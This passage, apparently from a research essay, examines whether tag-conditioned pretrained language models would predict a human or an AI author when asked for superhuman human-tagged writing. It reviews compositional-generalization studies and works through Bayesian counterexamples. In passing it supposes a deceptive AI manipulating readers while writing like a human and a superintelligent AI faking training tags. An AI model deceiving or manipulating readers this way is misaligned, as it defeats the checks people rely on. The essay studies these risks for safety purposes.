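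The doses also show how a model's behavior changes as the cell goes from withheld to rare. If 1,000 examples are enough, the model must already have been close to combining the tags, whereas a model that needs 100,000 may be learning the cell almost from scratch.

Another control replaces the words in the header with random strings, so that the model cannot rely on knowing English. Each tag value needs its own string. If each pair of values had its own string instead, like the hashed web domains of Gao and colleagues, the string for the withheld pair would get no training.

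The random strings have to be present from the start of pretraining, since new tokens added to a finished model can fail to combine for other reasons. They also need their own full-grid run, in case they control the model less well than words do. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that arbitrary codes can work as well as words. On Yelp reviews, their GPT-2 model with arbitrary learned codes satisfied both requests 59% of the time, compared with 55% for a version with ordinary English commands. The training data for both versions included every combination. If English tags have a recovery of 0.6 and random strings only 0.2, most of the success with English tags depends on their wording.

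### Why one run of each kind is too few

Training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in the seed usually reach almost the same loss but may respond very differently to a withheld cell.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only details such as the seed. The models in each set scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which cover behaviour that ordinary test data do not. Their systems are old by current standards, but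 the argument applies directly to a withheld cell, which is a stress test by construction.

Training models with different seeds also distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the training data favour a wrong answer, all the models should make much the same mistake. If the data leave the answer open, their answers should differ. Recovery scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 would mean that this training procedure reliably produces partial recovery. Scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 have the same average, but they would mean that the response depends largely on chance, so a developer who trained one model could not know which response it had.

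Transformers trained in the same way may share a bias toward one answer, so agreement among seeds doesn't prove that the data determine it. D'Amour and colleagues point out that choices made for convenience, such as the learning-rate schedule, can also change behaviour on stress tests. At least one extra run should therefore vary these settings as well as the seed.

The variance check by Gao and colleagues would not be enough here. They took one model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data, and the benchmark averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But a model may already have learned one way of treating its tags during the first 90% of training, which all three versions shared, and benchmark averages don't measure the response to an unseen header.

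With three seeds for every condition, the additional tests take 30 runs: nine for the doses, six for the other two ways of withholding, six for random strings, six for random blocks in the loss, and three for the untagged model without the cell. This brings the total to 54 runs and about 31,000 processor hours, or roughly 40 days on 32 processors. An experimenter without that much compute should reduce the size of the model before the number of seeds.

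## What earlier tests on unseen combinations found

No published pretraining run appears to have withheld a combination of authorship with quality or with date, though a company may have done this privately or somebody may have described it informally. The nearest evidence comes from models that write translations, reviews and dialogue, and from models that match images with captions. Some of these models handled unseen combinations almost as well as seen ones, while others failed almost completely.

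### Original French from original English

Translated text, which linguists call translationese, tends to be simpler and more explicit than text written directly in a language, and it keeps traces of the source language. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) wanted a translation system whose French reads like text originally written in French.

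Such a system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. In each pair, one sentence is a translation of the other, or both are translations from a third language. Either the English or the French can be original, but never both, so the tag grid's cell for original English with original French is empty.

Riley and colleagues tagged each training pair to show whether its French side was original or translated. Most corpora don't record this, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict it. They used news articles as examples of original text and, because labelled human translations are scarce, machine translations as examples of translated text. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish human writing from machine output, so this tag is the closest in the literature to an authorship tag. They also used the tag from the start of the translation models' training.

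They then gave the model original English and the tag for original French. No correct answers existed for comparison, so native French speakers judged the output. The speakers rated it more fluent than an untagged model's output in 32% of comparisons and less fluent in 27%. Compared with the same model's output under the tag for translated French, it was more fluent in 31% and less fluent in 24%. The raters agreed with each other only weakly. On a six-point scale for how well the output kept the meaning, the model scored 4.72 with the tag for original French and 4.67 with the tag for translated French, a difference that was not statistically significant. The untagged model scored 4.51, so most of the gain on this scale came from training with tags, whichever tag the user supplied.

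However, the BLEU score, an automatic measure of the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, fell from 43.9 for the untagged model to 41.5 with the tag. The references were translations, so output that reads less like a translation matches them less well. An experimenter who had scored output for the unseen combination against the nearest real documents would have concluded that the tag did harm.

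The evidence for this result also comes from only one language, French. The tagged French model beat the untagged one by half a BLEU point when each tag matched its references, but the tagged German model did not beat its untagged counterpart. Riley and colleagues suggest that the German training set, which had 5 million pairs compared with 41 million for French, may have been too small to split in two. They ran no human evaluation for German.

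### Output in the wrong language

This tagging method came from multilingual translation models, where a tag names the target language. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) credits Johnson and colleagues (2017) with showing that such a tag improves translation between languages never paired in training. For example, a model trained to translate between Italian and English and between Romanian and English can attempt to translate Italian into Romanian.

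Multilingual translation models often write in the wrong language when tested on language pairs they weren't trained on. *Improving Zero-shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) reports that a model frequently translated into whichever language the source language had been paired with in training. If Italian is paired only with English, the model can predict the output language from the Italian input without using the language tag. Similarly, if "human, high" is withheld from a pretraining run, all the high-quality text has the same author tag, so the tag is redundant on that text.

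How developers attach the tag makes a large difference. In the 2021 study, an extra token for the target language raised BLEU by 3.84 points from Romanian to Italian and by 2.69 in the other direction. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared several tag placements in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*. The best one left out the source language and gave the target language to the part of the model that reads the input, and it scored up to 8 BLEU points more than other placements on unseen pairs. A model that fails on "human, high" might therefore succeed with a different header, so an experimenter should try at least two formats before attributing the failure to the combination.

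If a model given the header "human, high" falls back on writing like an AI system, the error is much harder to notice than a translation that comes out in English instead of Romanian.

### Reviews with combinations removed

Zhong and colleagues built CompMCTG, a systematic benchmark for unseen tag combinations. It contains four sets of reviews, each with 8 to 40 combinations. Every set has a tag for sentiment. Depending on the set, there are also tags for topic, cuisine, tense, grammatical person and gender (apparently the reviewer's).

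The easiest protocol withholds one combination at a time. A harder one withholds half of the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of values in the test differ as much as possible from those in training. The hardest keeps only the minimum number of combinations needed for every value to occur at least once in training, which is 5 out of 40 for the largest set.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight methods built on GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. They also prompted LLaMA-2-7B and ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 version) with five examples. None of the eight methods used tags in pretraining. The one that they label CTRL is GPT-2 fine-tuned with control codes, whereas the original CTRL had its codes in pretraining. Accuracy is the share of requested values that a classifier finds in the output, averaged over tags and datasets. The table gives it for seen and then unseen combinations:

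| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Fewest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes (CTRL) | 79% → 75% | 78% → 70% | 78% → 66% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 84% → 80% | 81% → 70% | 80% → 58% |
| DCG | 80% → 77% | 78% → 68% | 79% → 59% |
| Distributional Lens | 85% → 56% | 86% → 50% | 88% → 51% |
| FUDGE | 59% → 42% | 57% → 41% | 58% → 41% |
| ChatGPT | 57% → 49% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 50% |

Each figure averages all four datasets. The two harder protocols are identical for the two datasets with only two tags, so those datasets contribute the same results to the last two columns. ChatGPT's drop is hard to interpret because the prompts used arbitrary codes such as "gender-0", which the model had to work out from the examples, and only the prompts for seen combinations had examples that matched the request.

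The first three methods train one model on all the tags together, as conditional pretraining does. They lost 3 to 4 points when one combination was missing and 12 to 22 points under the hardest protocol. But GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, which presumably included positive hotel reviews and negative film reviews, so the combinations were new only as sets of tags. The test therefore resembles keeping good human essays in the corpus without tags, which is an easier test than removing the essays.

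The averages also don't show which tag failed. The Mixture dataset has two sentiments and four topics, a layout much like two authors and three grades. If the experimenter removes positive film reviews, all remaining film reviews are negative, and the sentiment tag adds no information about them. With one combination withheld, DCG's accuracy on topic fell only from 95% to 94%, but its accuracy on sentiment fell from 74% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Under the hardest protocol, each topic occurs with only one sentiment in training, and accuracy on sentiment fell to 40%, which is below chance. DCG seems to have often written the sentiment that the topic had in training.

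Other results were less one-sided. On the same dataset, the model with control codes lost more on topic (89% to 77%) than on sentiment (72% to 66%). On Amazon reviews, which have two sentiments and six topics, DCG lost nothing on sentiment when one combination was missing. That dataset has 10,000 training reviews per combination, versus 600 in Mixture. DCG may have learned to follow the sentiment tag because it had more data, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

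The hardest protocol also breaks the chain of seen combinations that additivity requires. In one split of Mixture, the training data contained negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews of cars, so no chain connects "positive" to "films". The same is true of every unseen combination in the datasets with two tags, because each topic appears in only one training combination. On Amazon reviews, the model with control codes still got the sentiment right in 77% of these cases. Additivity and the training combinations cannot explain this, so something else helped, such as GPT-2's pretraining or a tendency of the network to learn simple rules.

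Gender is the tag most like authorship, because it describes the writer. With one combination withheld, the model with control codes matched the requested gender 61% of the time on seen combinations and 60% on unseen ones. This small drop is only weak evidence that the model generalizes, because its accuracy on seen combinations was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the classifier that judged the output was right for only 71% of real reviews.

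There appears to be no later benchmark that repeats these tests on models from 2025 or 2026.

### When a method learns each combination as a unit

FUDGE did badly in these tests because its classifier had almost no way to recognize the withheld combinations. FUDGE leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and reweights each possible next token by the classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to satisfy the request. Zhong and colleagues gave the classifier one output for each full combination, so the output for a withheld combination never received a positive example. A model with tags in its header would not have this problem.

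Zhang and colleagues compared a similar classifier with a simple prefix model, a small GPT-2 fine-tuned with an English command in front of each text. They used news articles with four topics and three lengths, and Yelp reviews with five sentiments and five lengths. For each test they picked one topic, such as sports, and removed the length from every sports command while keeping the articles. The model then had to write about sports at a requested length. Reviews went through the same procedure, with sentiment in place of topic. These are the shares of texts that satisfied both requests:

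| | Trained on all combinations | Combination unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix model, news | 61% | 59% |
| Prefix model, reviews | 55% | 54% |
| Classifier-guided model, news | 91% | 55% |
| Classifier-guided model, reviews | 64% | 5% |

The 5% is about what random choice among 25 combinations would give. The classifier-guided model's writing also became far less natural. The perplexity of its news articles, measured with a separate language model, rose from 12 to 57.

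A single classifier scored each command as a whole, and its training data included no command with both sports and a length. FUDGE's original design uses a separate classifier for each attribute and multiplies their probabilities, which is much closer to additivity. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for that version on unseen combinations.

The prefix model's small drop in performance is encouraging, but its fine-tuning data included sports articles of every length, though their commands didn't state the length. The model also satisfied both requests only 61% of the time when no combinations were withheld.

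Zhong and colleagues plotted how Distributional Lens, the method with the largest drop in their tests, fails. The method gives each tag value a region in a space of internal representations and searches for the place where the requested regions overlap. After training on four combinations of sentiment and topic, the regions overlapped in four places, one for each trained combination. The regions for "positive" and "films", a pair not used in training, hardly overlapped, so the method could not find a usable point between them.

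### Training that rehearses new combinations

Some researchers change the training so that models learn to recombine tags. In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used tags for the emotion of a dialogue reply and for its function, such as informing or asking. They fine-tuned a pretrained dialogue model on 18 of 24 combinations and tested it on the other six. With ordinary control codes, accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on emotion and from 43% to 34% on function.

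Their own method is DCG, which also appears in CompMCTG. It adds a penalty unless the model assigns the real reply a higher probability under its true tags than under made-up combinations with at least one wrong value. This encourages the model to use every tag, even one that is predictable from the others. DCG's accuracy fell by only 0.41 points on emotion and 0.11 on function. But it did not keep this advantage in Zhong and colleagues' tests, where it lost about as much as plain control codes when one combination was missing, and considerably more under the hardest protocol.

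After each trial update on one batch of reviews, Zhong and colleagues measured the model's loss on a second batch that recombined the same tag values, and trained on both losses together. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations by at most 3.64 points.

*MOSAIC* (2026), which develops control tokens for safety, avoids the problem by training the tokens together on sampled combinations. There are too many combinations to cover, so it assigns a fixed amount of training to each number of simultaneously active tokens. This is sensible when developers can obtain examples of any combination they need, but they can't obtain examples for an empty cell.

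The main runs of a withheld-cell experiment should use none of these methods, since the aim is to learn what ordinary conditional pretraining does, but the methods would make a useful extra condition. If "human, high" fails in the ordinary run and succeeds with DCG's penalty, the model in the ordinary run had probably stopped using the author tag on high-quality text.

### Frequency, partners and training time

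Wiedemer and colleagues had better results with CLIP. When finding the image for a caption, the models did about as well on objects that had never occurred together in their training data as on objects that had. The difference was slightly larger when they had to find the caption for an image.

How well a model did on a new combination depended on how often it had seen each object. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the counts with a geometric mean, which for two objects is:

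average frequency = √(f₁ × f₂)

If one object occurs in a million training images and the other in 100, their geometric mean is 10,000. To double it, a developer could add 300 images of the rare object or three million of the common one. Adding images of rare objects therefore improves the model with the least new data. The relationship held for several model designs and for training sets from 3 million to 400 million images.

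By this measure, the withheld run from the previous section should do well, because each tag value occurs in at least 12 billion tokens. But the formula doesn't include the number of different partners each value appears with, and DCG's failures on sentiment suggest that this number matters. Objects in photographs usually appear with many partners, while "high" appears only with "AI". Finding an image is also easier than writing a text. A search can look for dogs and then discard the pictures without a piano, whereas an essay must be both human in style and high in quality throughout.

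The length of training may matter as well. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on puzzles in which the prompt shows word forms for some combinations of features and the model has to supply a missing one. Early in training, the closest ending in the prompt influenced the answer more than the requested value did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model needed about 1.5 trillion tokens to pick the right form from four choices more often than chance, and about 3.6 trillion to write it out exactly. It had mastered the separate parts of the task hundreds of billions of tokens before it could choose the missing form.

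In these puzzles the model learns the combinations from its prompt, so the token counts don't apply directly to trained tags. But as in the puzzles, a model may follow "human" and "high" separately long before it can follow both together, so a failure after 60 billion tokens could mean that training ended too early. Measuring recovery at several checkpoints would show whether it is still rising.

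The better results mostly came from models that processed all the tags together, had many examples of each value, and had already been trained on texts of the requested kind. A pretraining run that drops all good human essays has the first two advantages but not the third. It also has a tag value that occurs with only one partner, a feature that accompanied DCG's worst results. Partial success seems most likely, with the author tag more likely to fail than the quality tag.

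### How far authorship resembles topic, length or language

Human or AI authorship is harder to identify than the attributes in these tests. Length means the same thing for every text, and nearly every word shows which language a text is in. Laubrock found no such consistent marker of authorship in his German texts, where properties that marked AI writing in one collection could mark human writing in another.

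He compared types of text, but the same may happen between grades of quality. Suppose ordinary human writing differs from ordinary AI writing mostly in its spelling mistakes and loose structure. Excellent human essays have neither, so a model that has learned "human" from ordinary documents will have learned little about what makes an excellent essay human. This can happen even if additivity holds, because the training data contain so few excellent human texts.

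Authorship also includes where the ideas came from. Desai and colleagues' documents include stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Tense and sentiment can be seen in the text, but the origin of an idea may not be. Given the header "human, high", a model could express the ideas an AI system would have had in convincingly human sentences, and a classifier trained on style would accept the result, so an experimenter should check ideas and prose separately.

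Authorship is in one respect easier to study than gender, the most similar attribute in CompMCTG. The best current models recognise AI text far more reliably than Zhong and colleagues' classifier recognised gender, so an experimenter could measure much more accurately whether the tag had worked.

None of these tests uses a quality tag. A positive review is no harder to write than a negative one, and a model that can write about sports at one length can probably do it at another. The earlier tests therefore measure whether a model can combine two descriptions of a text. Writing text that fits "human, high" also takes skill, and the model in the withheld run would have to separate what makes the best AI work good from what makes it read like AI writing.

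## Why passing a withheld test does not settle the superhuman case

Suppose the experiment goes better than the earlier tests suggest it will. Over several seeds, the withheld run predicts good human essays almost as well as the full-grid run, and its own text under "human, high" passes the checks for both tags. A developer might then argue:

1. The model composes its author and quality tags on combinations it never saw.
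2. "Human, beyond any human" is like those combinations in every way that matters.
3. So the model will predict a human author when it gets that header.

The experiment can support the claim that the model composes its tags. Leakage or the English words in the header could also explain the result, but the dose tests and the random strings can address most of that concern. If the model still succeeds under these controls, the claim is well supported.

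The claim that the cells are alike is much weaker. Reviews and prize announcements left in the corpus still show that good human essays exist, so the model's knowledge of the world agrees with the header "human, high". The corpus also indicates that no human has ever played chess as well as the best engines, so the model's knowledge conflicts with the header "human, beyond any human". A test in which knowledge and header agree can't show which one the model follows when they conflict. Withholding each of the other cells in turn doesn't help, because people and AI systems have written plenty of text for all six.

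The best reply is that a predictor can make a strange header more plausible by assuming a different world. Hubinger and colleagues mention this in a footnote about requests for extraordinarily good alignment research. The model might infer that the request is about a world in which the whole field is more advanced, which would limit how improbable the request seems and how weird the predictions become. Similarly, the model might take "human, beyond any human" to mean a human author in a society whose science is fifty years ahead of ours. This could happen, but the withheld test provides no evidence for it, because a good essay can be explained without assuming a different society.

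Composing the tags is also different from predicting a human. The human tag is an observation about a document, and some documents by AI systems carry it by mistake. A predictor that composes its tags perfectly therefore predicts what documents with both tags look like, whoever wrote them.

### A predictor that passes the test and fails the request

Take a predictor that believes AI systems wrote 0.1% of the texts tagged "human", and that these mislabelled texts are like other AI texts in quality. It also believes that a text reaches high quality with probability 0.01 if a human wrote it and 0.1 if an AI did. For the header "human, high", Bayes' rule gives:

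P(AI) = (0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

For quality beyond any human, let the two probabilities be 0.000001 and 0.01. Then:

P(AI) = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

With the same assumptions about labelling errors, the same predictor assigns a 99% probability to a human author in the withheld cell and a 91% probability to an AI author in the cell the developer cares about.

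The withheld test would not catch a model that gives 1% of its probability to AI writing. Such a model still gives each real human essay at least 99% of the probability it should, so its loss over the whole essay is at most 0.01 nats too high. By comparison, a header for a sixth of the corpus can lower the loss by up to 1.8 nats. The noise in the recovery score is far larger than the effect of a 0.01-nat difference.

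Lower error rates push the problem further out:

| Share of "human" texts that are by an AI | P(AI) for "human, high" | P(AI) for "human, beyond any human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1% |

All four predictors pass the withheld test, so it can't distinguish between them. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. If AI systems wrote 10% of the pages in a corpus and a detector missed 3% of those, about 0.3% of the pages tagged "human", or 3 in 1,000, would be AI-written.

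If the grade depends only on the text, the tags in this example also compose exactly as additivity requires. A higher grade gives more weight to the mislabelled AI texts among those tagged "human", so an experimenter who checked the model against the two-by-two rule would find nothing wrong.

One could object that a neural network doesn't carry out this calculation and might instead learn a simple rule, that text tagged "human" is always by a human. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar rule, "never predict any AI data", for a model trained on a corpus without AI text. They think that if any AI text gets through the filter, the rule no longer fits the data and becomes highly unlikely. That seems too strong for a real network. Suppose a model that follows the rule has an extra loss of 0.1 per token on mislabelled texts. If these are 1 text in 1,000, the rule adds only 0.0001 per token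 to the average loss, so a model could easily fail to learn the exceptions. But the more closely a model fits its corpus, the less it can rely on such a rule, so the objection is weakest for the most capable predictors.

### Truthful labels

The example also shows why Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to genuine training metadata. They want the commitment to be obvious to the model, so that the model never attributes an odd header to deliberate mislabelling. This moves the predictor down a few rows in the table above.

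A user who asks for "human, beyond any human" supplies a header that is not true of any document. Hubinger and colleagues consider false headers harmless outside training, unless the model has learned to predict any stream of data that looks like its training data. In that case, false headers could teach it that headers are unreliable.

A developer could fill the empty cell by tagging superhuman work by AI systems as "human", to give the model practice with the combination. But a good predictor would then learn that "human, beyond any human" means text by an AI, because every text in the corpus with those tags would be by an AI. Suppose the corpus has 50 million texts tagged "human", of which 50,000 are by an AI, and the developer adds 10,000 relabelled ones. The overall error rate for the "human" tag rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but the error rate in the newly filled cell is 100%.

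The developer could also change the grade instead of the author, by tagging the best human essays "beyond any human". This is safer, since the model would then respond with human writing. But the writing would be no better than what humans already produce, so the user would gain nothing over asking for "human, high".

### How models learn which tags to trust

Whether a few thousand false labels would matter depends on how models learn that a tag is reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two tags that were random six-character strings.

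They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about famous people, with most of the names replaced by made-up aliases. The training data also included definitions linking aliases to names, each starting with one of the two strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. They then trained the model on definitions for new aliases without any questions or answers, so the string was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When asked about the new aliases, the model followed definitions with the reliable string more often than those with the other. The difference was small but consistent over 20 seeds.

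In a further experiment, the strings were less reliable. When a string was correct half of the time, the model ignored it and judged definitions by whether they agreed with the answers. When it was correct 95% of the time, the string influenced the model more than the answers did. The model relied more on false definitions with the trusted string than on true ones with the distrusted string, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

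This is probably the best evidence for somebody who expects the human tag to hold. If a tag that is wrong 5% of the time can override contrary evidence, a tag that is wrong 0.1% of the time might carry more weight than Bayes' rule gives it. But the contrary evidence in this experiment was five training questions per alias, whereas in the counterexample the quality of the text favours an AI author by 10,000 to 1. Also, the strings marked whether a statement was true, and a model could learn that without learning anything about who wrote the statement.

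There are other reasons for caution. The model did better on questions about names when the definitions carried a third string, which it had never seen, than when they carried the trusted string, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. The result reversed when they trained on all the data together. They worked with toy data and mostly with fine-tuning, although a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. They also mention a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that the model answered questions about those documents better.

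Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the reliability of each string as a whole. They did not test a string that is reliable in one context and unreliable in another, which is what a developer would create by relabelling superhuman AI work. A model that can learn how far to trust each tag may also be able to learn how far to trust each pair of tags.

### Withholding rarer and rarer work

A developer could accept all this and reply that they never meant to rely on one withheld cell. The experimenter can withhold human writing at a series of increasingly high grades and check whether the model starts to write like AI authors before the top of the human range.

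Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for deciding when a user should stop asking for more capability. They would write a list of requests, each less likely than the one before, and measure how the model's capabilities improve along the list. The user would stop when the improvement stops, because asking for more than the model can do brings no benefit and makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. The experimenter can use the same kind of list and also measure the predicted author.

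Each run would leave out all human writing at or above one grade and keep the AI writing. The experimenter would sample text under the missing header, remove the header, and take the tag readout. If the header stayed, a model that copied it would output "human" even for mislabelled text it would otherwise classify as AI writing. As in the single-cell test, the experimenter would then compare the readout with the readout for real human documents of the same grade.

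For the predictor in the counterexample, with 0.1% of labels wrong, the results might look like this:

| Human texts that reach the grade | AI texts that reach the grade | P(AI) under the human tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 67% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 91% |

The turn is visible well before the last row. In a corpus with 50 million human documents, the grade that 1 in 10,000 reaches still has 5,000 real documents for comparison, and if 23% of the samples read as AI-written, a few hundred samples are enough to notice. The experimenter can also calculate the error rate that the model has learned, because 23% corresponds to odds of 0.3 to 1, and dividing those by an evidence ratio of 300 to 1 gives about 1 in 1,000. A developer can use this curve to estimate roughly the highest grade worth requesting.

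If the curve stays flat, the developer learns less. The readout uses only the text, so it can detect an AI author only if the text reads like one. A deceptive AI that writes to manipulate its readers might well write like a human. The top grades are also hard to assign. If only 1 in 100,000 human texts truly reaches a grade, and the grader makes one large mistake per 100,000 documents, about half of the human texts in that grade could be there by mistake.

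Extending a flat curve past the best human document is riskier still. Up to that point, real documents show how quickly human work becomes rarer as the grade rises. Beyond it, the model's estimate depends on its extrapolation of what people could write, which no document constrains. Human ability might taper off gradually or stop abruptly. Suppose only 1 text in a million is mislabelled, and the share of human texts drops from 1 in a million at one grade to 1 in a trillion at the next, while 1% of AI texts reach each grade. The probability of an AI author then jumps from 1% to 99.99%.

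Hubinger and colleagues describe another way for the curve to turn late. A predictor assigns some probability to the possibility that a superintelligent AI already exists and can fake any observation, including tags. As requests become less likely, that probability stays about the same while the probability of a human author keeps falling, so the AI author eventually becomes the more likely one. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10 million to such an AI having produced the document, and its labels are otherwise perfect. At a grade that 1 in 100,000 human texts reaches, this adds only about 1 percentage point to the probability of an AI author, which would be easy to miss. At a grade that 1 in 100 million would reach, the AI author is ten times as likely as the human one.

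A graded test can therefore show that a model has a problem within the human range, and roughly where that problem starts. It is much worse at showing that a model has no problem above that range.

### Games in which better play exists

Another approach is to use a small domain where the training data stop at some level of skill but the experimenter has access to better work. Chess is convenient because players have ratings, which estimate their strength from game results, and engines can measure the quality of a move.

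In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can make this happen. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choices. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose weak players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but 73% of the time at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Because the players make different mistakes, a low temperature removes most of them.

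The model in this example outplays the people it imitates without involving a stronger author, human or AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants superhuman work from a predictor of humans. But the gain depends on the best move already being the most popular one. If no mathematician has found a proof so far, the most popular next step probably doesn't lead to one.

*Transcendence* doesn't test an author tag, but an experimenter could add one. The training data would contain human games up to a rating of 1500 and engine games at all strengths, with tags for the rating and for whether the player is a human or an engine. The experimenter would then request a human at 2000 and compare the model's moves with real games by humans at 2000 and by engines of equal strength. Sampling should stay at temperature 1, so that effects of temperature aren't mistaken for effects of the tag. The experimenter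 could also raise the requested rating in steps and check the moves against real human games at each step, up to the level of the best human players.

If the model played like a stronger human, this would be evidence that a network can extend a scale of skill under a human label. But the test would not include the conflict with world knowledge that arises in the superhuman case. A frontier predictor's training data includes the fact that no human plays at the level of the best engines, whereas a model trained only on chess games has no information about whether humans rated 2000 exist.

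Return-conditioned models offer a similar test that does not involve authors. They learn from records of play that each start with the total reward the player went on to earn, and a user asks for good play by putting a high number there. The user can ask for a higher total than any record contains, and the experimenter can run the model's actions and count the reward.

Such a model can fail even when the user asks for a reward that it saw in training. Imagine a game with one safe move, which always gives a reward of 5, and one gamble, which gives 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Every record with a reward of 10 comes from a player who gambled. A model that predicts these records well will therefore gamble when the user asks for 10, and it will average 1 when it could have had 5. When asked for the best result, the model imitates whatever most often produced that result, much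 as it imitates an AI author when asked for superb text. The failure in the game shows up immediately in the score, while imitating the wrong author does not.

### AI systems fill the top grade in mathematics

Chess was long the standard example of a field with superhuman work, and mathematics may now be another. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of manuscripts by an unreleased model. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are central to the study of prime numbers. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human with this result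 would receive an instant Fields Medal.

It is still uncertain how many of the results are correct. OpenAI warned that there could be issues in some of those without a formalization, a version of the proof written in a language such as Lean that a computer can check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a formalization at about 42%. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

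Suppose that a good part of it holds up and enters the next pretraining corpus with accurate tags. In mathematics, the combination "AI, beyond any human" then goes from no documents to hundreds, while "human, beyond any human" still has none. In the counterexample, this raises the probability that an AI text reaches the top grade. If that probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the probability of an AI author under the human tag rises from 9% to 91%, with no change in the labelling errors. The news coverage has a similar effect, because a model trained on Kontorovich's remark learns that an AI found this sort of result and no human had.

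Errors among the manuscripts would distort the grade. If a developer tags all 722 as "beyond any human", the model learns that the top grade includes confident papers with broken proofs. The developer could reserve the grade for formalized results, but the computer would check only the code, not the paper. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. The study found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

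The author tag is also not always clear. A person edited the text of the zeta paper to make it easier to read. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier batch from OpenAI used existing ideas from the literature without proper credit. A strict labeller might tag all of these papers as mixed.

The harder case will come when mathematicians write their own accounts of the results, as they must if the field is to absorb them. A textbook chapter on the zeta result would have a human author and could count as better than anything people had written before. If the tag records who wrote the prose, the developer can truthfully label the chapter "human, beyond any human", and the cell is no longer empty. A model trained on such chapters might respond to that header as its developer hoped, by predicting a human author, but that author would be explaining something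 an AI worked out.

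## Whether results from small models carry over to frontier predictors

The experiment proposed above uses models with 1.6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion, and Castillo and colleagues' larger model has about 3 billion. A frontier predictor is far larger, trains on far more text, has learned far more about people and AI systems, and usually goes through long additional training before anyone uses it. Each of these differences could change how closely its output matches the tags in its header (its tag obedience).

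### Larger models

The most direct evidence on size comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of artificial tasks from a fixed stock of modules. Each module is a set of weights, and adding a few modules together gives a small network that defines one task. A second network receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce the task network's output. Redhardt and colleagues kept some combinations of modules out of training and tested the second network on them.

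Given enough training tasks, larger networks did better on the combinations withheld from training. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the score (R², where 1 is perfect) was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of describing the task, including English sentences and worked examples. This result was not guaranteed, because a larger network also has more room to memorise its training tasks. Part of the explanation may be that memorising takes much more capacity as tasks combine more modules. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, while Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for a general solution grows only linearly with the number of modules.

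That argument doesn't help much with authorship tags. In the withheld run, the model sees five cells made from five tag values (two authors and three grades), so learning each cell separately is about as hard as learning each value. With twenty kinds of author and ten grades, a large model would benefit much more from combining the tags.

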